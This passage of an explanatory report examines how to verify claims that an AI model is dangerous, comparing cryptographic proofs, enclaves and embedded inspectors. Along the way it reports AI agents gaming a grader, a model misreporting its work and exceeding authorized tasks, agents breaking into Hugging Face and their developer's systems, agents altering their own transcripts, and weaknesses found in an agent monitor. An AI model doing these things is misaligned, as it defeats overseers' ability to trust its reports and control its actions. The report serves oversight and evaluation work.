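Schrottenloher's main idea came from an earlier paper by Google researchers about a different quantum algorithm. The hardest part of adding two points is a division, which designers usually carry out with a version of Euclid's method for finding common factors. The method repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts two numbers. Earlier circuits kept several other large numbers in memory during these steps. The newer approach is to run Euclid's method on its own, record the choice made at each step, and replay the record afterwards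 to get the answer. The record takes less space than the numbers it replaces.

Gidney writes that his team knew about this weakness when it published the proof. Anyone who read the team's previous papers could work out the secret, and the team didn't expect it to last the year. He thinks the problem is general, because circuits for breaking elliptic curves use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum circuits, so a team that wants to hide an improvement to one of these parts has to hide it everywhere else too.

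Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that the secret lasted 63 days. That figure should not be treated as typical, because Google had already published the most important ingredient. A secret with no closely related published work might last longer.

Schrottenloher's preprint also gave researchers better grounds for trust than the proof had, because they can read the design, run the code and look for mistakes in both. His own tests had a gap, since he saved time by simulating whole arithmetic operations rather than individual gates, but anyone who doubts the result can run the slower gate-level test.

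### Knowing that an answer exists

Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same outcome with other secrets. The first is that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and because quantum computing is a small field, he thinks this could easily multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. He says Google's paper led directly to a new public challenge on the same problem.

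ECDSA.Fail, which opened in late May, was a contest of this kind, and one of its organizers had co-written Google's paper. Over about eight weeks, the contestants and their AI agents produced more than 400 accepted improvements. Long and colleagues score each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its gates, and by 26 July the best score was just over 50% lower than that of Google's low-gate circuit. The comparison slightly favors the contest circuit, because the contest let one of the two points be an ordinary known value, while the fast version of the attack needs both to be quantum data. A version adapted for the attack needs more gates than the contest circuit, but fewer gates and fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits. It gave the correct output on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs.

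The contest copied Google's way of generating tests and used the same class of circuit. An AI agent could change a circuit, have a program score it within the rules and keep whatever worked. Claims that a program can check are much easier to prove in zero knowledge, and they are also the ones people can search for automatically. So the secrets best suited to this kind of proof may be among the easiest to rediscover.

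His second reason is that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Aaronson had made the same point in April, when he doubted the secret would last once other groups knew a smaller circuit was possible. One of Aaronson's readers gave an example from 2017, when someone announced an attack on a conventional encryption method without the details and someone else worked it out within a week.

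Google's announcement gave competitors clues about the hidden circuit. Each coordinate of a point on the elliptic curve is a 256-bit number, so 1,175 qubits can hold only about four and a half of these numbers. Trail of Bits used figures like these to work out what the circuit had to achieve. Earlier designs based on one common form of Euclid's method needed an extra 512 qubits to keep the division reversible, and Google's total left no room for them. Anyone trying to match Google therefore knew which problem to solve first and that someone had solved it. Google could have revealed less by proving a looser limit, but defenders needed the tight one.

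Defenders wanted to know the size of Google's circuit, but that information was also useful to anyone trying to build one. Schrottenloher, who presents his circuits as a match for Google's, was just the first to succeed. This overlap makes it hard to divide a dangerous result into a safe part to announce and a harmful part to hide.

Gidney's third reason is the risk of rubber-hose cryptanalysis, cryptographers' term for beating someone until they reveal a secret. A proof hides the solution but identifies who has it, much more reliably than a rumour would. This risk was small in 2026 because nobody could have used Google's circuits then. But Gidney writes that if large quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to prove that you alone knew a drastically more efficient attack.

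### Was the proof better than publishing?

Babbush and Neven (2026) make Google's case for the practice in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, saying that a proof lets people verify a threat "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". They had consulted the US government beforehand, and they urged other research teams to do the same. Babbush and colleagues add that security researchers already delay publication for longer when a flaw is hard to fix, as with faults in computer chips.

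The proof made the warning more credible than the number alone would have been, at least once Google had patched the program, and Schrottenloher's circuits later confirmed the number. The added credibility was useful, since some of Aaronson's readers dismissed the announcement as marketing. Another reader asked whether Google was only protecting its intellectual property. The proof couldn't settle that question, because it showed that the circuit existed, not why Google had kept it secret.

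It did much less to keep the method from attackers. Google's own deadline for moving to cryptography that quantum computers can't break is 2029, so two months of secrecy covered a small part of the time defenders need. Since nobody had a machine that could run the circuits, those two months probably didn't prevent any attacks. Gidney now considers the benefits negligible and the drawbacks many, and writes, "We should just publish openly."

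Many cryptographers had favored publication from the beginning. When Aaronson first heard about the proof, he thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and didn't publish the result. The security researchers he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such questions, that the answer was to publish, and that people who still relied on vulnerable systems perhaps needed to be frightened.

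Trail of Bits declined to judge whether Google was right to withhold the circuits, because it hadn't seen them. But it pointed out that researchers who hold back the details of a flaw normally release them later, often 30 days after a fix is available, because defenders learn from them too. A proof can persuade people that they need to act, but it can't replace that later release. Secret work is also hard for other researchers to build on.

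In April, Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, described Google's proof as a new disclosure model, but the researchers who produced the next few circuits didn't adopt it. Schrottenloher wrote that a full discussion of Google's reasons was outside the scope of his paper, and made his result fully reproducible, as earlier researchers had. Long and colleagues released the source of every circuit in their contest. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, a July preprint, gives an explicit design for an attack with 835 qubits, though it needs about 24 times as many gates as Google's low-qubit version.

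## What would a valid proof leave open about a hazardous AI finding?

Trail of Bits was able to forge a proof because Google's checking program had flaws. Even if a developer's program has no flaws and the cryptography holds, a sceptic who accepts the proved statement may still have good reasons to doubt that the model is dangerous. The number of reasons depends first on whether the developer claims that the model can do something or that it can't.

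### One success is enough

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. The model completed the whole attack on one range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, which was enough to show that it could. It never completed the other, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this didn't necessarily show a weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. That caution was sensible, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

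It takes many failed attempts to show that a model is unlikely to succeed at a task. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row, and the result applies only to one task with one set of instructions and one budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected that more would have improved the results.

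Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims of danger better than claims of safety. Such a proof shows that the prover has a witness, and one successful run can be the witness for the claim that a model can do something dangerous. There is no comparable witness for the claim that the model can't do it, because that claim covers every possible prompt. A developer can prove that its model scored zero on a test, but a stronger test might have given a different result.

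The advantage shrinks when the claim includes a rate. To show that a model succeeds 60% of the time, the developer also has to account for its failures, and nobody else knows how many there were.

### Reporting only the best runs

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues explain that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they couldn't have known which of about a thousand runs would succeed. Together, the runs cost almost $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. A proof covering only the successful run would be valid, but it would make the discovery look far cheaper than it was. The danger would still be real, since many attackers could afford $20,000.

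Selection is a bigger problem for claims about reliability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists how developers score their own security tests. OpenAI counts one of its internal cyber ranges as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass it about 81% of the time. OpenAI discloses the rule, but a proof that showed only "passed" would look the same for this model as for one that never failed.

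Developers can also choose which model's score to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that one leading laboratory had tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. A developer could attach a valid proof to a score chosen this way.

The main remedy is for the developer to commit to a plan before testing, by publishing hashes of the weights and the test along with the number of runs and the marking rule. The proof must then cover every run in the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting test results, has items on whether developers made such a commitment and whether they tested earlier versions without reporting them.

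The random choices in each run also need a source that the developer doesn't control. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%. It would succeed in six or more of ten runs only about 5% of the time, but a developer that tried 20 sets of ten would have a 62% chance of getting at least one set like that. The developer could then commit to the random numbers that had produced it. If the numbers instead came from a lottery draw held after the commitment, the developer couldn't use rehearsals to choose them.

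The developer could still register 20 plans and publicise one, so the commitments need a public log that nobody can edit. Readers can then treat every missing result as if it had gone against the claim, counting it as a failure if the developer says that its model is dangerous and as a success if it says that the model is safe.

### Planting the result

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the answers, often by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Carlini and colleagues noticed a version of the problem when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, and the model referred to published instructions in a few cases. They therefore concentrated on flaws that nobody had reported, since a model can't have memorized those from public text.

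This deals with careless developers better than with dishonest ones. A company could pay a human expert to find a new flaw, train the model on the expert's report, and then prove that the model produced the attack. The proof would be valid and the flaw would be new, but the model wouldn't have discovered it.

Planting the answer in the prompt is easier to prevent, because a useful prompt can often be harmless. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. A developer could make a similar instruction part of the public statement and hide only the model's reply. Preventing a developer from planting the answer through training calls for a double-blind evaluation, in which outsiders write the tasks after the developer has committed to its weights.

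### A convenient test or a weak grader

South and colleagues write that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Even independent test-makers misjudge how hard their tests are. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws, models try to use each flaw to run code of their choice on the target. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way in the standard setup. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 50% has solved about 77% of the solvable tasks. A developer could also make its model look harmless by filling a secret test with impossible tasks, or frightening by making every task easy.

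Outsiders can judge a secret test better if the developer also runs a public model on it. AISI's scores on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, are easier to interpret because AISI tested several models on it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. If a developer proved that an old, freely available model also passed its secret test, the new model's pass would worry few people.

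Grading can fail even when the tasks are good. In CyberGym, another benchmark, models have to crash a program using a particular flaw. According to Epoch AI, leading models can crash the programs in at least 95% of cases when any flaw counts, so a grader that accepted every crash would pass almost everything. CyberGym therefore tries the same attack on a copy of the program with that flaw repaired, and rejects the attack if the copy crashes too.

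Models can also get around a grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test in July in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to obtain secret codes by breaking into a program, but worked out the codes without breaking in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, believes OpenAI's grader would have accepted the codes. If so, a zero-knowledge proof that the agents had passed would also have been valid.

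### A different model, or a different world

In 2026, critics pointed out that Mythos Preview did no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several security tests. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Publishing a hash of the weights beside each score would have prevented some of the confusion.

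Small numbers of runs also make versions hard to compare. The newer version AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the newer one about 18% of the time. AISI had other evidence of improvement, including the Cooling Tower result.

The public statement should also record which safety filters were running, since a hash of the weights alone doesn't cover them.

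The hardest gap to close is between the test and the real world. AISI's ranges are small networks with no defenders, where the model starts with access and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Carlini and colleagues report that the model produced 181 working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine, compared with two from Opus 4.6, but their test version lacked the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. Committing in advance and counting every run don't close this gap. That takes more realistic tests, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

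### How much can a program check?

A computer can check nearly everything about a working software exploit. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, so anyone with an unpatched copy can test whether the attack works. For memory errors, standard tools distinguish real flaws from false reports so reliably that all 112 of the errors Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real.

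The check can be even more complete for programs that hold money on a blockchain, because a computer can also measure the harm. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how someone could prove that a hidden series of transactions takes a blockchain from one state to another, such as one in which an account has been emptied. Only hashes of the two states need to be public. The proof system follows the same rules as the live network, so replaying the transactions there would have the same effect. To be useful, the statement being proved would also have to specify a loss, since a sceptic couldn't tell from the two hashes alone that anything bad had happened.

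In a simulated network attack, a program can check whether the attacker reached its goal, but people have to judge whether the network was realistic. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. Software can confirm each milestone, but AISI's figure of about 20 hours for a human to complete the attack is an estimate, and so is any conclusion about which real companies would be vulnerable.

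Biological danger is much harder to check, because the important evidence comes from people in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

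AI may still have helped despite that result. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which later ones have surpassed. But those models did very well on written biology tests, and a proof of those scores would have suggested far more danger than the trial found.

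Cryptography can protect only parts of a trial like this. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the tasks didn't know which participants had used AI. A hash could fix the date of a secret plan, and a proof could confirm that the statistics were calculated correctly from signed results, but neither could confirm that a participant's cells were alive. Selective reporting is a danger here too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the examples of a team that measures eight outcomes and reports two, and another that runs three trials and publishes only the positive one.

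Deceptive behaviour is perhaps the least suited to automatic checking. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond its authorized tasks. A program could compare a model's account with a log of its actions, but someone has to decide whether an omission was meant to deceive or just kept the account short. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A sceptic would need to know what standard OpenAI had used, and would probably want to read the transcripts.

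Reading the transcripts may not be enough. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July incident and left much of the reading to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. It also found that the agents under investigation had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A hash of an altered transcript would only prove that nobody had changed it after the hash was made.

### Six successes in ten

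Suppose a developer pauses a model and announces that it completed a secret cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts. The developer built the range and ran the test itself, and it won't publish the range because some of the attack techniques would work on real networks. AISI reported the same score for the newer Mythos Preview, but AISI built that range and ran that test.

If the developer publishes only a hash of its records, a sceptic learns almost nothing. The hashed files "could be empty", as Carlini and colleagues say of their own, or the developer could have written the transcripts by hand.

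A zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed model wrote every command in all ten transcripts, although it would apply to an integer version of the model and would have to cover far more text than today's provers can handle. But the developer could still invent the network's replies and adjust them until the model succeeded. That would defeat the lottery draw, because the model's next command depends on the last reply as well as on the random numbers. Only a proof that also covered the simulated network's software would prevent this, and it would take enormously more computation.

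An enclave could run the original model and the whole simulated network, then sign the score together with hashes of both. A sceptic who trusted the hardware would then know that the developer hadn't typed in the network's replies. But the developer could still have built the network so that the first file the model opened contained the database password.

| What a sceptic might ask | Hash of the records | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave run |
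|---|---|---|---|
| Did this model write the commands? | Unknown | Yes, in its integer version | Yes |
| Did the network really reply this way? | Unknown | Unknown, unless the proof covers the network too | Yes, if the network ran inside |
| Were there only ten runs? | Unknown | Unknown, without a plan in a public log | Only if a public log records every start |
| Had the model trained on this range? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, unless an outsider brought the range |
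| Is the range a fair test of danger? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The enclave does best in this example, and adding an outside evaluator would improve it most. If AISI brought its own range after the developer had committed to the weights, the developer couldn't have trained the model on that range or made the range easy. A public log could show that there were exactly ten runs.

Even then, ten runs would give only a rough success rate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is about 26% to 88%. If the developer had promised to pause any model that succeeded more than half the time, this result wouldn't settle whether the model had exceeded that threshold, since a model with a true rate of 40% would do at least this well about one time in six. The result would still support the weaker claim that the model can complete the attack.

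### Who gains from being believed?

A developer may exaggerate a danger to impress investors or to encourage rules that burden its rivals. When people accused Anthropic of hyping Mythos Preview, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for finding them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

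A proof about one model can't show whether earlier models could have found the same flaws on the same budget, which was the disputed question. To find out, the developer would have to give earlier models the same tasks and budget, much as Hong and colleagues gave one group only internet access for comparison. Without this test of earlier models, a company could truthfully prove that its new model does something alarming even if an older model already did the same.

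The cost of a pause is also evidence. OpenAI probably lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch, and companies don't usually give up sales to look frightening. This evidence is weaker if the model would have failed commercially anyway.

A developer that wants to sell a model has the opposite incentive and benefits from a true but low score. It could get one by using few tokens, poor instructions or an early version of the model. In one set of tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do. A company could apply the same limit, leave out the warning and prove the result. It could also run the test only a few times. If its model succeeded in 5% of attempts, ten runs would all fail about 60% of the time.

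Outside evaluators with a large budget and a free choice of prompts are the best protection against this, and the log of every run also helps. But a developer that has already seen a dangerous result in private can leave the run unregistered. None of these methods can force it to produce a proof, and outsiders would have no reason to ask for one.

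## When does a trusted inspector do better than a proof?

Proofs and enclaves work best for settling whether a computation took place, but a trusted inspector does better when people disagree about what the result means. In these disputes, developers already show a few outsiders the evidence in confidence, and the outsiders publish a judgement. Several such inspections took place in 2026, on very different terms.

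### AISI and Claude Mythos Preview

In April, AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on tests that AISI had chosen. It told the model to attack and connected it to the target networks. Besides the two cyber ranges, AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

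AISI published the scores and the model's failures, and said it doubted how far the results applied to well-defended networks. Taxpayers presumably paid for the work, but AISI didn't explain in its post what terms Anthropic set for access. Readers have to trust AISI on how realistic the ranges were and, since AISI published no hash of the weights, on whether it tested the model Anthropic was withholding.

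AISI's verdict was more persuasive than Anthropic's own, because AISI has no model to sell and had run other companies' models on the same range. But sceptics were still arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated when Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about two months later.

### METR at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, OpenAI let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke to nine researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

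OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR kept the right to say whether it thought important information was missing, and stated at the top of the report that none was, except where noted.

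Readers had to trust three people's reading of a very large amount of material. They also had to trust OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although METR found no sign of redaction. The AI agents that did much of METR's reading were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR said it couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

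### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders had often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

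Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work too. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

The terms of the arrangements differ a good deal, as two of them show. The details come from two UA.News articles that relay TechCrunch's reporting, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

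| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed questions, models and dates |
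| Whom they can talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can keep out of print | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| What the evaluators can say about the gaps | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether they agree | The conditions and limits of their work |

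OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. The public can't check whether OpenAI keeps this agreement.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He seems to be right on these terms, since employees don't usually need the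 company's approval to talk to a colleague.

Funding arrangements also vary. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

### What people can do that a proof can't

Inspectors can question the test itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model gaming its scoring). A proof of OpenAI's scores on those tests wouldn't show how well they capture these behaviors.

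Inspectors can also adapt their tests as they learn. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR reported in October that they had found a number of new weaknesses. A proof of a fixed test doesn't suit this kind of work, because each attempt depends on what the attackers learned from the last one. Inspectors who doubt a hazardous finding could work the same way, changing the prompt or the target to see whether the danger persists.

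Finally, inspectors can ask for what the developer left out. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the shared message board, including some from the first set. METR tested the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. A valid proof about the first 285 transcripts wouldn't have shown that about a thousand more existed.

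### How inspections go wrong

An inspector can become too close to the company it inspects. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide.

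A company can soften an evaluator's report without paying for it, simply by being free to refuse the next one. METR, to its credit, acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Bucknall and colleagues also note this bargaining power, pointing out that as long as outside testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to be tested.

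New laws may change this. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028, and the EU's code of practice already commits its signatories to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. But under the Illinois law, the developer still hires the auditor, and the audits check compliance rather than whether a particular finding is real.

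When the finding is that a model is hazardous, sceptics may suspect the opposite bias, because an organisation whose donors worry about AI has some reason to confirm an alarming claim. Its agreement may not convince people who think the developer is exaggerating.

Every inspector who sees a dangerous document could leak it or have it stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets will probably attract more skilled attackers.

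The inspection teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its programme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell objects that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months, but it had six days at OpenAI.

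Rivals may accept the same inspector if it inspects all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so each had some reason to believe that METR wasn't working for a competitor. But all four companies are American. A Chinese laboratory asked to match an American company's pause would have to trust an American non-profit or a British government institute.

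Arms-control treaties deal with distrust between rival states by letting each side send its own inspectors. For a hazardous finding about an AI model, that could mean showing a working attack to a rival state's experts, who may be among the people the developer most wants to keep it from. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the rival can check it with its own software without seeing the attack, though the rival would still have to trust whoever chose the test.

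### Why evaluators need secrets of their own

An inspection also has to protect the evaluators' own secrets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that without this, outsiders can't fully trust the results.

Evaluators usually send questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise to store nothing, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic's outside testers relied on such a promise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify these promises. To protect their fully private questions, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, kept them off commercial servers and tested OpenAI's o3 on a separate "semi-private" set.

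The test method may need to stay secret along with the questions. Bucknall and colleagues use the example of Volkswagen, which fitted some cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed, then switched the pollution controls to a setting that passed. Volkswagen might not have managed this without knowing the test procedure in such detail. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

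One objection is that secret tests are hard to criticize. If the public can't see the questions, a bad evaluator can use confidentiality to avoid scrutiny as easily as a bad developer can. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could publish more when a test isn't sensitive.

Another objection is that evaluators do better work with the developer's help. After METR, then called ARC Evals, audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more information without learning what the test is. This works especially well for a developer that has paused, because it wants the evaluators to find the danger. It can share its prompts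 and techniques while the evaluators keep their questions secret.

Developers don't usually need to read the evaluator's questions. They want to know that the evaluator isn't breaking the agreed rules or trying to extract the model, and watching everything is the easiest way to find out. A neutral intermediary could watch instead, if both sides could agree on one. An enclave can partly replace the intermediary, because both sides approve the program before it runs.

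### A procedure that combines inspectors and cryptography

Suppose a developer has paused a model that it says can carry out a serious network attack. Here is one way to divide the work between inspectors and cryptographic tools.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and of the settings it used, such as whether the safety filters were on. It also publishes a hash of its original evidence.
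2. Several bodies each write a test without showing it to the developer or to one another, and publish a hash of the test and the number of runs. The developer's critics should be able to choose at least one of the bodies. If one writes an absurdly easy test, its results will stand out from the others.
3. A neutral company hosts an enclave. The inspectors check its attestation and send it their encrypted tests. The enclave confirms that the weights match the published hash, runs every test on this model and on an older public one, and enters each run in a public log.
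4. The enclave encrypts the answers so that only the inspectors can open them. They read the answers on machines with no network connection and judge whether the attacks would work outside the test.
5. Each body signs a statement that lists the hashes and gives two grades, one for the danger and one for its confidence. A body that disagrees says so in its own statement.
6. Once people have fixed the software that the attacks exploit, the developer and the inspectors release the evidence, tests and answers, and anyone can compare them with the hashes.

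People have tried parts of this, mostly with material that would do little harm if it leaked.

| Step | Done in practice | No public example yet |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the model | Researchers have committed to openly available models in prototypes | A developer commits to a model it has paused |
| Sealed tests from several bodies | AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each used private prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Bodies from rival states test the same paused model |
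| Run in an attested enclave | Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one GPU in its own cloud | A neutral company hosts a leading model through long agent runs |
| Inspectors alone read the answers | AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself | Inspectors do the same with a working attack |
| Signed, graded statement | AISI and METR publish judgements under their own names | Several bodies grade a danger and tie the grade to a model's hash |
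| Open the hashes later | Anthropic has set deadlines for opening hashes of software flaws | Inspectors open a sealed test and its answers |

The confidence grade might be the easiest missing piece to supply. MINT Lab reports that AVERI published a framework in January 2026 with four "AI Assurance Levels", which could be a starting point. The danger grade is harder to supply, because the inspectors would have to agree on what counts as serious before they saw any answers.

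The procedure also has to let inspectors pursue anything odd they notice, which a plan fixed in advance would prevent. They could therefore run the planned tests first, explore afterwards, and log both stages. If the model succeeded only on the fortieth exploratory attempt, the signed statement should give the number of attempts.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. Involving more organizations would lengthen these delays, particularly if some answered to governments that distrust one another. A developer that wanted to use the procedure in an emergency would have to negotiate most of it beforehand.

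The last step fails if the answers never become safe to release. In that case, a new panel could examine the sealed records some years later and use the hashes to confirm that the first inspectors saw the same records. If the developer and inspectors had hashed the records in a Merkle tree, they could release the harmless parts, such as the instructions to the model and the number of failed runs, and keep the rest sealed.
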